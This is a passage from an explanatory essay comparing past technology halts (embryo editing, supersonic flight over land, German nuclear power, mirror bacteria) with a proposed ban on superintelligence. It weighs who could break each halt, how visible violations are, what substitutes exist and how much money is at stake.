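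The comparison with AI is limited because no accident records exist for superintelligence, and because a reactor accident can't kill everyone. Engineers had decades of records from hundreds of reactors, so Jarvis and colleagues could compare the deaths from coal with a fairly well-understood risk.

### Genetically edited children

At an international summit in December 2015, scientists said it would be irresponsible to create genetically edited children until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was "broad societal consensus" that it was appropriate. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions for lifting its proposed ban.

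Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In a survey published in 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none expressly permitted it.

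The halt has held fairly well, since these are still the only three publicly confirmed cases. Most families lose little from it, because couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually test their embryos and choose a healthy one. After 11 years the world has met neither of the summit's conditions, which is a worrying sign for anyone hoping for a quick consensus on superintelligence. In 2019, Eric Lander and colleagues proposed a moratorium with a fixed initial period, perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself, but governments never adopted it. By 2025, start-ups were raising money to develop embryo editing, so the halt may be weaker than it looks.

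He Jiankui's violation put three children at risk, and governments then had time to tighten their laws. With superintelligence, a single violation might cause the catastrophe.

### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested public tolerance by producing more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with the booms. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over American land.

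The ban was easy to enforce, because an airliner can't break the sound barrier secretly. It lasted 52 years before President Trump ordered the agency to repeal it in June 2025. Concorde crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. How much the ban contributed to this is unclear, since Concorde also burned a great deal of fuel and Congress had stopped funding an American rival in 1971.

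The rule limited speed, although the problem was noise. A quiet supersonic airliner still couldn't have flown over land at full speed, so companies had less reason to develop one. In early 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. A compute cap could have the same flaw if it prohibited large models however safe they were. To avoid that, the law would have to let developers earn an exemption by solving the safety problem.

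### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and life on Earth mostly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and many of the viruses and other organisms that limit bacteria might be unable to attack it.

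Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and doing so would probably take at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had worked towards making mirror cells, warned in *Science* that such bacteria could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They argued that nobody should make one unless there was compelling evidence that it would be safe, and that funders should not support the work.

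The halt on mirror life is the closest precedent for stopping short of superintelligence, because scientists acted on an argument about something that doesn't exist. They would also keep mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting medicines because the body is slow to break them down, and which chemists can make without creating anything alive. Scientists still disagree about where to stop, for instance whether to allow a mirror ribosome, the machinery a cell uses to make proteins. That resembles the dispute over which AI abilities count as precursors of superintelligence. It is too early to say whether the halt will hold, since nobody is able to make mirror life yet.

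### How AI compares

Halts are easier to maintain when few people could break them, violations are easy to see, a good substitute exists and stopping costs little money. The table gives a rough comparison:

| What people halted | Who could break the halt | Visibility of a violation | Substitute | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some DNA experiments | A small number of laboratories | Low | Other experiments | Little at the time |
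| German nuclear power | A few power companies | Very high | Coal and imports | Billions of euros a year |
| Edited children | Many skilled laboratories | Low before birth | Embryo testing | Little so far |
| Supersonic flight over land | A few airlines | Very high | Ordinary airliners | Uncertain |
| Mirror bacteria | Nobody yet | Low | Mirror molecules | Very little |
| Superintelligence | A few companies now, more later | High for data centres, low for research | Existing AI, for many uses | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |

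The condition for a halt that AI best meets, for now, is a small number of actors. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, about as few as could fly a supersonic airliner. But that number could grow, because a model of a given capability becomes three times cheaper to build every year, which airliners did not. Large data centres are almost as easy to detect as nuclear reactors, but the research that reduces the need for them is as hard to detect as an experiment on an embryo.

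Existing AI is a better substitute for the more advanced AI that a pause would delay than people usually assume. Barnett and his colleagues at Mechanize argue that nothing can replace AI able to do every job, but a halt would leave hospitals and firms with models they have barely begun to use. Germany's nuclear phase-out shows why the quality of the substitute matters. If existing AI saves few lives, a pause could cause far more extra deaths than the phase-out did.

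Money is the biggest difference. Berg's colleagues were postponing experiments, and almost nobody loses much money by not making mirror bacteria. AI companies have raised and spent enormous sums expecting better models, and they can afford to lobby against a halt for as long as it lasts. Germany did close profitable reactors over their owners' objections, but it had broad public support and didn't have to persuade China to do the same.

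This pressure would make a halt harder to start and more likely to end too early. It would also make Barnett's fear less likely to come true, because rich companies would have strong reasons to keep pushing to lift the ban. The bans on supersonic flight and gene-edited children have lasted partly because relatively few people wanted to end them, whereas many people, including patients hoping for a cure, would want to end a ban on superintelligence.
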